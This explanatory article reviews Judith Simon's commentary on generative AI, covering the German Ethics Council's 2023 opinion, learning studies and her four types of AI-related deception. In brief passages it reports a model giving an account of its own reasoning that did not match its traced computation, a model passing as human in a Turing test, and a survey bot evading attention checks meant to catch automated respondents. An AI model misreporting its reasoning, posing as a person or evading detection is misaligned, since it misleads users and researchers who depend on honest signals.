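# Judith Simon's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI

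## Who is Judith Simon, and what did she say about AI in 2023?

Judith Simon is a philosopher and professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. Since March 2023 she has commented regularly in public, mostly in German, on ChatGPT and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Some of her comments are her own opinion, and others she made on behalf of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions. The two are easy to confuse because she led the council's work on AI.

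According to her German Ethics Council member profile, *Prof. Dr. phil. Judith Simon*, Simon took a master's degree in psychology in Berlin and then a doctorate in philosophy in Vienna, where she ran a research project on epistemic trust from 2011 to 2016. Epistemic trust means relying on a person, an institution or a tool as a source of knowledge, such as relying on a website for a medicine's dose. Philosophers distinguish it from trustworthiness, which means deserving that trust. Simon edited a handbook on trust and philosophy in 2020, and a year later she co-wrote an article on whether people should trust the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app. She had been working on trust in technical systems for more than a decade when ChatGPT appeared.

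Simon has held her Hamburg chair since 2017. She sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019, joined the Ethics Council in 2018 and was its vice-chair from 2024 until June 2026, as Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon* records. That same month the European Commission appointed her to the Scientific Panel for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. She is one of the panel's 60 independent experts, according to her research group's news page. Since then, she has spoken about European AI rules as an adviser to the Commission.

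### ChatGPT in brief

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue and produce text. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, demonstrated how this works at a Deutscher Ethikrat web event in December 2023, transcribed in *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023). She typed "Angela Merkel flew to" and let one of OpenAI's models continue. The model works in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a syllable. It assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It completed the sentence with "China" on the first run and "Jerusalem" on the second, although the training data made "Washington" much more likely. The model did not look up where Merkel had flown. Weßels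 added that developers had since begun to connect such models to search engines, which partly fixes this problem.

At the same event, Simon gave two reasons why ChatGPT had spread so fast. It produced plausible, high-quality text without any relation to truth, and it was free and as simple to use as a search engine. In a magazine interview that autumn, she also denied that there had been great advances in the technical foundations. She attributed the change to mass use, which resulted from a business decision to open the tool to everyone. That explanation may be adequate for November 2022, but it is a poor account of the following year, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Weßels noticed that people around her had stopped asking what ChatGPT could do and started asking what it could not.

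### The 2023 opinion

The council published its 287-page report, "Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence", on 20 March 2023. It had set up the working group in August 2020, with Simon as spokesperson. The group questioned experts on the technology at a public hearing in February 2021 (transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021).

The sources give two dates for parliament's request. Simon (2023), in *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, her slides for the December event, dated it to March 2020 and attributed it to the parliamentary groups together with Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Alena Buyx (2023), the council's chair, dated Schäuble's request to October 2020 in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*. The council's opinion and its English summary, the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines*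 (2023), give the same month. The work must have begun before October, because the group had existed since August. An approach in March and a formal letter in October would fit both accounts, but that is a guess.

By Simon's account, the council finished the content in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The published text mentions the chatbot as an example of software whose writing people often cannot recognise as machine-made, and again in the education chapter. But Simon conceded in December 2023 that the council had not examined in depth what was special about large language models. It had looked at tutoring software, diagnostic aids, social media algorithms and public offices' scoring systems. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), a council leaflet from March, described ChatGPT's writing as partly impressive and partly absurd. Buyx admitted in the Deutscher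 Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2023), the council's newsletter, that she had not expected ChatGPT to arrive with such force. Simon said in the autumn interview that the development had rolled over her too, which irritated her because she followed the field so closely, and that she still wavered in her verdict on ChatGPT.

Three people presented the opinion to the press. Buyx opened and spoke on medicine. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and one of the council's deputy chairs, covered the philosophical foundations, education and public communication. Simon covered the relations between people and technology, public administration and the themes common to all four fields.

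Buyx, rather than Simon, made the boldest claim of the day. She asked whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind, and whether future machines could act with intentions in the full sense. Her short answer was "no". She left the longer answer to Nida-Rümelin, who argued that human reason is inseparable from having a body and that people cannot hand their responsibility to machines or share it with them. The council's written position is a little more guarded. For example, its members called it "questionable" whether even complex machines could ever have practical reason. They also defined strong AI as a system that has mental states, insight and emotions, which goes beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking. Under that definition, no performance, however good, could prove Buyx wrong, so her "no" is easier to defend than it sounded but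 less informative about what machines would be able to do.

### Extending and diminishing

Simon introduced the test that the council wanted people to apply to uses of AI. She said that people make technologies for a purpose, but the technologies then affect people in turn. They open up some options and may close others, possibly elsewhere or for someone else. The test is whether a given use extends or diminishes what people can do and decide, and with it their "authorship", the council's word for being the source of one's own actions.

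Simon's statement and the English summary imply a series of steps, though the council never numbered them. One first establishes how much of a human task has been delegated to a machine, whether a small part, most of it, or all of it, which the council called replacement. One then lists everyone the change affects, including people who never use the system but live with its results, and asks whether each of them can now do and decide more than before, or less. The answer may change over the years, since people lose abilities that a machine now exercises (deskilling) and become dependent on it without anyone having planned it. One also checks that a human is still responsible for the outcome, because Simon treated the diffusion of responsibility as a failure separate from the loss of options.

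Public administration, the field Simon covered at the press conference, offers a good example of how software can widen an official's options. The council discussed AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts a job seeker's prospects of returning to work. Before such software, an official at the employment office relied on a file, a conversation and a hunch. The software adds a forecast based on many earlier cases, which the official can use to correct the hunch and to treat similar people alike. The council accepted that such systems can give intuitive judgements a firmer basis.

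If the office reserves its training courses for people with better forecasts, a job seeker with a poor forecast who asks for a place is refused. He may never learn why, and he cannot argue with a score as he could with a person. His conversation with the official about what he needs also gets shorter, and the council thought that this conversation can be critical for a person's sense of being able to act at all. Critics of AMAS had objected that it put budget goals ahead of individual need.

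The official's gain may not last either. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them, which is called automation bias, and after a few years she may be signing decisions she no longer makes herself. The council wanted someone to examine a countermeasure that would reverse the usual duty to give reasons. Officials would have to justify following the software but could depart from it without explanation.

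The test lacks a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Taken literally, Buyx's version, that AI must extend human flourishing and must not diminish it, would forbid almost any system that leaves somebody worse off. Simon was more careful. She said explicitly that wider options for some can go together with narrower ones for others, and in the press release of the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) she asked people to look closely at whose options widen and whose narrow. Speaking about the use of data, she added that some people's gains should not come at the expense of others, least of all disadvantaged groups. She also wanted requirements on transparency and non-discrimination to be stricter the more deeply a system intrudes and the harder it is to avoid.

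The council also set a limit, taken from German law, that good consequences alone never make a decision lawful, because certain rights of the person hold unconditionally. The employment office therefore could not defend itself by citing the number of cases it dealt with per day. It would have to show that the man it refused could inspect the decision and object to it. The test gives an order of priorities rather than a calculation, so two careful people could apply it to the same software and still disagree.

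### The other one per cent

Simon raised a doubt about prediction that applies even to accurate software. If a program puts a 99% probability on someone committing a crime, she said, we can still never know whether the person in front of us belongs to the other 1%. She described an unbridgeable gap between a probabilistic forecast and the individual case.

If 1,000 people each receive that score for reoffending and the score is accurate, about 990 of them will offend again and about ten will not, but no one can identify those ten from the score. More data might improve the forecast, but as long as it remains a probability, some people with such a score will not reoffend.

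The argument is a reason not to treat a score, however high, as a fact about the person. It is no reason to prefer a judge's hunch, since a judge without software is also guessing about the individual and may well guess worse. The argument is strongest where a decision prevents the evidence that could prove it wrong. A man who stays in prison because of his score, for example, has no chance to show that he was one of the ten. Simon returned to the theme in December 2023, when she asked what happens if institutions rely more and more on statistical forecasts and come to see people mainly as members of a group.

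Newspapers seem to have been more interested in the contrast between humans and machines than in these questions of who gains and who loses, judging by the press digest on Perlentaucher's *Ethikrat* page. Andrian Kreye of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* understood the opinion to mean that AI must remain a tool under human control. Björn Hayer welcomed it in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* as the legacy of the Enlightenment, and he liked the idea that AI should extend human action, for instance in evaluating large amounts of data. Perlentaucher's editors contrasted him with the columnist Sascha Lobo, who a day earlier had not rated people so far above machines and was, by implication, much less pleased with the council.

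### "A very conservative instrument"

Simon's most easily misread remark from 2023 became the headline of an interview in the November/December issue of the foreign-policy magazine *Internationale Politik*, *„KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument“* ("AI is a very conservative instrument") (Simon, 2023). The editors took the headline from her last answer but dropped the words *so gesehen* ("seen in this way"), which refer to the sentences just before the remark.

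Asked whether AI brings more advantages or disadvantages, Simon said it offers many opportunities but also carries risks, which are greatest for people who are already disadvantaged. As examples, she cited systems that predict whether someone is creditworthy or will commit a crime, noting that these concerns come before any discussion of generative AI. Developers train such systems on data that reflect existing inequality and injustice, and she said the greatest danger is that the systems carry these into the future.

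Suppose a bank's clerks turned down applicants from one district for twenty years. The bank's records then contain few repaid loans from that district, so a model trained on those records gives its residents low scores. The bank turns them down again, and its next set of records shows the same pattern.

Simon said AI has this built-in conservatism unless people actively work against it, by technical means among others, a condition the headline also omits. Developers and officials can therefore correct it, which makes her claim weaker than her word "inherent" suggests. The council had already pointed to one way of doing so in its 2023 opinion, which observed that data-based systems can also uncover historical injustices and human prejudice. Bias is easier to measure in a scoring model than in a clerk, whose bias leaves few traces, because anyone with access to the model can run thousands of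 test applications through it and count the results. Whether AI conserves injustice more than the officials it assists is thus an open question in each case, and Simon did not compare them. Her claim also applies readily to generative AI. She said in December 2023 that the older problems of bias and discrimination remain there, and a model that continues text according to the patterns in its training data will repeat the prejudices among those patterns unless somebody intervenes.

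A system that learns from old data can produce something new, and Simon did not say otherwise, though the headline alone could suggest that she did. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 proposal by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". Such a discovery has no bearing on whether a lending model keeps rejecting the people whom clerks used to reject.

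## What does she think ChatGPT does to learning in schools and universities?

Simon thinks ChatGPT makes it easy for students to skip the tedious practice that would make them competent. How much that matters depends on what education is for, and she had a view on that before ChatGPT appeared.

Simon said that she and the Ethics Council had started from a very broad idea of education, in which people develop their personality and judgement and take part in society. An educated person can also assess what they know and act on it. She therefore doesn't see digital technology in schools as an end in itself. She was speaking on *Werkstatt Gespräch*, a podcast by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung), in an episode that probably dates from the second half of 2023, judging by its remarks on the AI Act.

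Few teachers would disagree with this idea, but it doesn't help much without the council's test of extending and diminishing. The test then applies to what a pupil becomes able to do. The quality of her work is only a clue to that, because a program may improve her homework yet leave her less capable.

### Tutors, robots and cameras

On the podcast, Simon went through the three kinds of school technology that the education chapter of the 2023 opinion covered, none of which was ChatGPT.

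Simon had few objections to tutoring programs, which drill vocabulary or mathematics, adapt to the learner and take over only a small part of a teacher's work. She hoped they would suit people who learn at different speeds and people who learn better from text or from pictures. The second hope is doubtful, because the psychologist Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008 and found no adequate evidence that matching lessons to learning styles helps. Simon also warned that the programs could make teaching more uniform.

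The telepresence robot was an unusual case. It stands in the classroom so that a child who is ill for months can attend lessons and even whisper with classmates sitting nearby. This clearly expands what the child can do.

Simon considered classroom analytics unjustified. These systems use cameras and microphones to estimate whether pupils are paying attention or what they feel. She said Germany did not have this kind of monitoring, and that pupils should feel free to look out of the window. The software's accuracy also varies with sex and skin colour, and critics doubt that anyone can reliably read emotions from faces. All council members opposed the technology as it then worked, but some could imagine a less invasive version that measured the attention of a whole class, while others rejected the idea outright.

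### Who sees the data, and who gains the time

Heinrich asked which aspects of learning behaviour only humans should judge. Simon replied that she was more interested in which humans may use the data, and for what purpose, since the software records it anyway. In her own work, for example, the learning platform Moodle shows her when her students were online, so she could confront someone who claimed to have done the homework but had never logged in. She wondered whether she should have that information at all.

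The purpose matters because one use of the data can ruin another. The hosts suggested that shy pupils might risk more mistakes in front of a machine. Simon agreed, but only if the mistakes don't affect their grades. Yet fairer grading is often a stated aim of the same software. Likewise, a pupil who knows that her teacher can read her chatbot log will be slower to admit that she doesn't understand fractions.

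Philine Janus, the other host, objected that a ninth-grader cannot refuse a program the class uses. Simon said this was a basic problem of pupils' autonomy that existed before AI. She concluded that standards, above all for privacy, must rise as pupils have less chance to opt out. She added that it makes no difference to the pupil whether a ministry or a single teacher made the software compulsory.

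Janus also asked whether AI could make up for Germany's shortage of teachers. Simon, giving what she called her personal opinion rather than the council's, said pupils could do some repetitive exercises at home with software, which might free some resources. She did not believe this would end the shortage, and said schools would have to become more attractive places to work and learn.

She was "extremely sceptical" (translated) of the general claim that technology frees up time. Email is faster than letters, but people now expect faster replies. New tools also take time to learn and maintain, and Heinrich pointed out that the council's own call for more teacher training would add to the load. The email example shows only that saved time can disappear. If a teacher spends two fewer hours on worksheets, her school decides whether she gets a larger class or more time with struggling pupils.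 Simon's follow-up question about which activities we want to keep time for is the more useful part of the argument.

### From cheating to the purpose of learning

ChatGPT was a central topic at the Deutscher Ethikrat web event "AI in the Classroom" on 13 December 2023. Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, the council member who chaired it, noted that pupils' attainment in the newly released PISA results was the lowest since these international school tests began in 2000. She asked whether AI could help, or whether tools like ChatGPT would hinder learning and creativity. She said some people had wanted to ban ChatGPT, but it had soon become clear that a ban would not work.

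Simon was assigned to present the Deutscher Ethikrat's position on AI and education, and she added the question of whether ChatGPT raised new problems. For schools, she answered in her slides with a passage from the council's opinion. People had first worried about how to set fair exams when nobody knows whether pupils wrote their own homework. According to the council, ChatGPT also means deciding again what education is for, which knowledge matters, and which skills learners still need or may no longer need.

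That passage is the council's joint text, and it leaves the question open. Simon went further in 2025, speaking for herself.

### The skipped steps

In *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("Thinking remains a duty"), an interview with Theresa Sommer for the higher-education network Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, Simon discussed the most pressing ethical questions about generative AI at universities. She mentioned privacy, discrimination and the working conditions behind AI systems, then turned to the purpose of learning and teaching. She said many students now delegate at least part of their reading and writing to generative AI, and some of their research and programming. People forget, she said, that we mostly acquire expertise by laborious repetition. She asked how much someone must have programmed before they can find errors quickly and reliably enough to leave the programming to ChatGPT and only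 check it, and how many texts they must have read and written before ChatGPT can improve their writing.

Students have the same incentive as everyone else to use AI to save effort, and she did not suggest that they are lazier than other people. An employee who saves effort this way still delivers the report her employer wanted, but a first-year student's essay is useful mainly for what the student learns by writing it.

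Suppose a lecturer asks for 2,000 words on whether a city should make its buses free. Anna reads four articles and starts to write that free buses will reduce car traffic. When she goes to cite a survey, she notices that most of the new passengers in it used to walk or cycle, so her argument no longer works. She spends an unpleasant evening on the problem and ends up defending free buses because they help people with little money.

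Ben gives the assignment to ChatGPT and gets back a fluent essay that mentions both the traffic and the former pedestrians, several paragraphs apart. He reads it, finds it convincing, changes some words and hands it in. Both essays may get the same mark. But Ben never had to notice that the two points conflict, and because he hasn't read the articles, he would find it harder to notice in the finished text. He is doing the checking that Simon described without the practice that would make him good at it.

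Ben could have written a draft first and then asked the chatbot for the best objection to it. He might have learned about the pedestrians sooner than Anna did, and he would still have had to repair the argument himself. Simon's argument is against the way Ben did use the chatbot, and it is compatible with this alternative. She said that, with enough experience, people can use ChatGPT to improve their own writing.

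### What experiments on learning have found

Simon cited no studies for this argument in the interview, but researchers have since tested several parts of it. The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising mathematics. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answer.

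During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. Then everyone sat an exam without AI. The pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Many had asked it for the solutions. The pupils with the hint-giving version did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. GPT-4 is an old model, and it made many mistakes in these exercises. A better model would raise the practice scores further, but pupils who copied its answers still wouldn't learn.

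*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin for the AI company Anthropic, came close to testing Simon's own example, programming. Fifty-two mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill Simon said people need before they can hand over the programming. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

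Evidence on essays is thinner. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. That fits Ben's case, but forgetting one essay doesn't show that they would be unable to write the next one themselves.

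In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues report a large benefit. Each of 194 physics students at Harvard took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group work and problem-solving, with the two halves of the group swapping formats between lessons. The students' median gain from a test before the lesson to one after it was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically took less time. The teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and instructed it to reveal only one step at a time. The students took the second test right after the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of what they still knew a month later.

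These experiments support Simon where the tool performs the step the learner is supposed to be practising. They count against any wider claim that using a chatbot is bad for learning, but she did not make that claim. They also studied people who were acquiring a skill, so they do not test the council's worry that people who already have a skill will lose it, for example that an experienced programmer who delegates everything for five years will become worse at finding errors.

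### Examinations and the good side of ChatGPT

When Sommer asked how universities should respond to generative AI, especially in their examinations, Simon first said that its most positive effect was to make teachers ask again what education should achieve and which methods come closest to achieving it. This is limited praise, because the benefit comes from a real problem the technology causes. Lecturers had long set term papers on the assumption that students would learn to read, write and master the subject all at once. Now that ChatGPT is available, a good paper no longer proves that a student has learned to do any of these.

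Her solution is to decide what each course is mainly for. For courses about reading and content, she currently uses oral examinations and handwritten crib sheets. For a course about writing, she suggested that students write in class and give each other feedback on the process. She admitted that none of this may be new.

A student can have ChatGPT summarise a book the night before an oral examination, but he then has to answer questions about it without help. Oral examinations have drawbacks she did not mention. Examining 60 students for 20 minutes each takes 20 hours. The format also favours people who speak easily under pressure, while the shy learners from the podcast, who do better when nobody is testing them, may do worse than on paper. And it cannot replace a long written assignment, in which someone like Anna discovers a mistake on page two.

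Simon also objected to what she called a "total push" (translated) to use generative AI in universities. Its supporters argue that graduates must be ready for the labour market and that students use the tools anyway. She accepted both premises but denied that they oblige lecturers to teach with AI. She did not want to train students for economic efficiency. She also thought it inconsistent to criticise AI's energy consumption and then use AI for all sorts of things in class. She said her job includes teaching students how AI works and where its limits are, but also reading Leibniz or Marx with them.

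Simon is right that students' use of chatbots doesn't by itself justify putting them on the syllabus. But the Turkish experiment supports a stronger argument against her. If students will use a chatbot anyway, and the ordinary kind does the most damage, a lecturer who offers one that gives hints may reduce the harm. Simon's refusal leaves them with whatever chatbot they have on their phones, though her examinations would at least give them a reason not to rely on it.

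### Who benefits

When asked what university leaders should do, Simon returned to the council's test and added a rule of thumb that they should always check how a technology affects those who are already marginalised and have the least power. Bias is one reason. She said computer scientists can usually correct it only for a particular context, which is difficult with a tool that people use in every context. She had the same concern about systems that predict students' success.

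In April 2026, the education news site bildungsklick interviewed Simon about using AI in schools sensibly, fairly and transparently. Universität Hamburg announced the interview, which was headlined "Who benefits and who doesn't?" (translated).

Simon's argument about practice suggests that relying on ChatGPT is riskier for weak writers than for strong ones. A student who already writes well can give it a draft, reject the bad suggestions and lose almost nothing. A weak writer may get more immediate help, but has more to lose by leaving the work to ChatGPT because he still needs the practice. Yet a patient, inexpensive tutor available at midnight is most valuable to pupils whose parents can't help with homework or pay someone who can. Which effect is larger will depend a good deal on whether schools provide a tutor that makes these pupils take the next step themselves.

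## Why does she say generative AI makes it harder to know whom and what to trust?

Simon thinks generative AI makes it harder to know whom and what to trust because it can mislead people in four related ways, which she calls "quadruple deception". She explains the idea in a 2025 article for the journal *Social Epistemology*, whose abstract appears in the University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025), and in a shorter post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*. *Generative AI* (Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, 2024) had already outlined the four types. Simon wrote that discussion paper with a legal scholar and a computer scientist for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, which publishes such papers without adopting their views.

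### When is trust right?

Simon's premise is that, with few exceptions, it is right to trust someone or something if and only if they are trustworthy. A patient can therefore go wrong by trusting a quack, or by distrusting a competent doctor and refusing a treatment that would have cured him. Simon thinks both mistakes can do harm, so she can't recommend general suspicion as a way to avoid being fooled.

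Philosophers often discuss one exception, the parent who leaves a teenager in charge of the house in the hope that being trusted will make him reliable. The premise also needs to specify a purpose, because a chatbot can deserve trust for correcting commas but not for working out a child's dose of paracetamol. Simon allows for this when she writes of a level of trust that matches what a system can really do.

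Deception leads people to trust too much or too little because it impairs their judgement of who is trustworthy. Most people can't test a doctor's knowledge or a newspaper's research, so they rely on signs such as a title, a fluent answer or a familiar face. Generative AI can produce these signs without the knowledge or the person they used to indicate. People who don't know this trust too much, and once they find out, they may start to doubt real doctors and newspapers as well.

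Simon also says that a correct answer from generative AI is a case of "epistemic luck", because the system only calculates what is plausible. Pritchard similarly argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that the technology is an unsafe source, roughly one whose answers could easily have been false, and that we therefore can't gain knowledge by trusting it.

"Luck" is too strong a word for much of what current systems do. At an August 2026 press briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the Tübingen AI safety researcher Jonas Geiping said that developers now have models solve a great many test tasks and reward them for success, so the models learn from more than which words tend to follow each other. If a model names the capital of France correctly every time, it isn't doing so by luck. The argument works better for questions that a model gets right nine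 times in ten, if it sounds just as sure when it gets them wrong.

### One chatbot, four deceptions

An invented case helps tell the four types apart. A health insurer puts an assistant called Lena on its website, and a customer, Jonas, writes to it at night about his back pain and low mood.

Jonas sees a first name and a photo and thinks he is writing to an employee. This is the first type, deception about whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. Simon's own examples are a user who mistakes a chatbot for a customer agent and, more worryingly, clients who mistake software for a psychotherapist. The insurer misleads Jonas whether it chose the photo to fool customers or its web designer just used a template.

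Simon notes that this worry is as old as Alan Turing's test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character.

When Jonas learns that Lena is software, he may expect only what software can do, which Simon would welcome. But he may also stop believing messages from the insurer's human staff. Simon fears that this loss of trust could spread from one institution to public communication as a whole.

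The second type of deception is about what AI can do. Simon's example is ELIZA, a simple chat program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Users credited it with empathy even when they knew it was software, and their reaction turned Weizenbaum into a critic of AI. Suppose Jonas carries on talking to Lena, and the replies are so kind that he feels understood. Perhaps nobody told him that Lena cares about him, and the designers' warm wording and his own tendency to humanise machines were enough, though advertising may have helped.

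Simon thinks this matters most in therapy, because clients expect a therapist to take an interest in them as well as say suitable things. She grants that defenders of strictly behaviourist therapy could accept a chatbot as a full substitute. But in a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, adults who used Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, improved more than people on a waiting list and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. In Simon's view, they were wrong about the bond. If they improved anyway, the impression of a relationship may sometimes provide the benefit she attributes only to a real one.

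Next, a fraudster uses the language model behind Lena to write to Jonas in the insurer's name and ask for his bank details. This is the third type, deception through content made with AI, and here somebody does deceive on purpose. Simon's examples are fake scientific publications with invented references, and deepfakes, which are forged pictures, videos or recordings. Simon and colleagues add misleading evidence in court and cloned voices that criminals use to defraud relatives.

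Finally, the insurer builds Lena into the search box of its customer portal. Jonas searches for the letter that approved his physiotherapy and reads that he may have twelve sessions, but the letter says six. The fourth type is deception about what the tool is doing. A search retrieves existing text, whereas a language model writes new text. Simon asks how she can trust her email program, or her own memory, if the message she "finds" may not have existed before she looked for it. The insurer misled Jonas by putting a text generator where people expect to find documents, even though nobody lied to him about his physiotherapy.

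In the post, Simon attributed this fourth type to the integration of generative AI into other software. In *Dis/Trusting Generative AI?*, the abstract of an April talk in Aachen, Simon (2026) attributes it to "function creep", the use of a tool for purposes it was not made or tested for. This term is broader, since it also covers people who start using a letter-drafting program as their lawyer. It also fits the technology's history. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) recall in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* that developers first made these models for language-processing tasks, and that the public was largely unprepared for ChatGPT when it arrived two years after GPT-3.

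Simon's contrast between searching and generating is less sharp now that many chatbots search the web and link to existing pages beneath a newly written summary. The links help people who click on them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models may well do better, but a reader who sees only the summary still can't tell which parts of it come from the pages.

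### Five forged videos in a hundred

People can easily underestimate the harm of misplaced distrust. Suppose 5 of 100 videos of politicians are forged. A viewer who believes them all accepts 5 forgeries, while one who has heard about deepfakes and doubts them all rejects 95 genuine videos. Even a viewer who judges nine in ten correctly, whether forged or genuine, will on average accept half a forgery and reject 9.5 genuine videos, making ten mistakes in total, twice as many as the viewer who believes everything.

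The numbers are invented, and if 50 of the videos were forged, the skilled viewer would do far better than the believer. Some mistakes are also worse than others, since believing one forgery on the eve of an election may do more damage than doubting ten real videos. But as long as forgeries are rare, telling people where a video comes from may help more than telling them to look harder.

Experiments have found misplaced distrust as well. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when researchers labelled them AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians can win back some support by dismissing a true report of a scandal as misinformation. This worked for written reports but hardly for video, which suggests that video had kept more of its value as evidence than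 Simon feared.

Simon warns that faked statements and faked evidence can reduce trust in politics, the media and science, whether or not that trust is deserved. She calls deepfakes a major threat to democracies. She and her colleagues point to election campaigns in Slovakia, the United States and the European Union, and conclude that text and images "ultimately lose their evidential value".

The Ethics Council's 2023 opinion had discussed the same danger in relation to social media. That chapter dealt mainly with software that selects or removes what people write, rather than the text-generating software Simon discussed later. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin said platforms want to keep users online to show them advertisements, so they offer content based on each user's past behavior. The selection looks objective, but it narrows the range of information and opinion. Companies also delete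 false or hateful posts by their own rules and may remove too much. He acknowledged that digital communication gives many people access to information that few once had, and that researchers dispute how far it endangers democracy.

### Remedies that can mislead

The Leopoldina paper examines two technical remedies and warns against expecting too much of either. The first is explainable AI, methods that give reasons for a system's output after the fact. In the paper's example, a bank's software rejects Mr Schmidt's loan application, and a second program gives his age and low income as the reasons. Simon and colleagues say a complex neural network has no single real reason of this kind, and different methods, each technically plausible, often give completely different explanations. A dishonest bank could even use explanations to deceive, by combining a discriminatory system with a program that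 always produces respectable reasons, and outside testers would be unable to detect it.

They say a language model's account of its own reasoning is no more reliable, and they found it hard to imagine a technique that could trace which parts of the context had led to a particular text. This was too pessimistic, because in March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match the computation they had traced.

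The paper's practical advice is more convincing. People can accept an opaque system where mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, such as when it turns keywords into an email. Courts should be extremely cautious about AI summaries of trial records, because checking them properly could use up the time saved. Where an explanation is essential, the paper favors simpler models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, even if the results are worse.

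The second remedy, de-biasing, means adjusting a system so that it does not repeat the prejudices in its data. This is difficult to get right. Google's Gemini, for example, depicted the founding fathers of the United States, who were all white men, with different skin colours and genders. The same adjustment might be welcome in an advertisement. Developers have to decide when it is appropriate, and users seldom learn what they decided. The paper therefore argues that people who may be affected by discrimination should have a say.

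### Scientific studies and polite requests

Simon was a guest on Deutschlandfunk's *Campus und Karriere* on 23 October 2025, in an item that Universität Hamburg lists as "AI language models undermine scientific studies" (translated). The headline may be stronger than what she said. Her own writing uses fake papers as its example from science. *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution* (Acquier and Cossey, 2025) discusses a pseudo-scientific article that lists the AI model Grok 3 as a co-author, and argues that such papers are now cheaper to make and harder to detect.

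Her first type also causes problems in research, since researchers can learn little about people from an online survey if machines are answering it. A few weeks after the broadcast, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an AI program that filled in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the standard questions researchers use to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

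On 22 October 2026, Mike Herbstreuth interviewed Simon for Deutschlandfunk about the humanising of AI, under the headline "Should we be nice to chatbots?" (translated). Her published view is that such systems only simulate empathy. On that view, there is no reason to be polite for the chatbot's sake, but there is reason to worry about products that invite affection. Two days earlier, Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mein Kumpel, der KI-Bot* (2026) reported that about a third of 10- to 17-year-olds feel better understood by a chatbot than by a person.

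Others draw stronger conclusions about design. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, argue that the natural feel of these conversations makes them convenient but also misleads people. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) goes further than Simon and claims that talking to current chatbots often offends human dignity.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

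Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, said at the Science Media Center briefing that the evidence on whether language models harm or benefit society was still at an early stage. Simon's gravest claim is that some users killed themselves because they believed chatbots were friends or therapists. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made a similar accusation when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Such cases are a reason to look for a danger, but we can't infer from them how common it is.

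She relies mostly on argument to support her claims about the effect on society. She also draws on a 2024 World Economic Forum report that ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, based on a survey of what experts feared.

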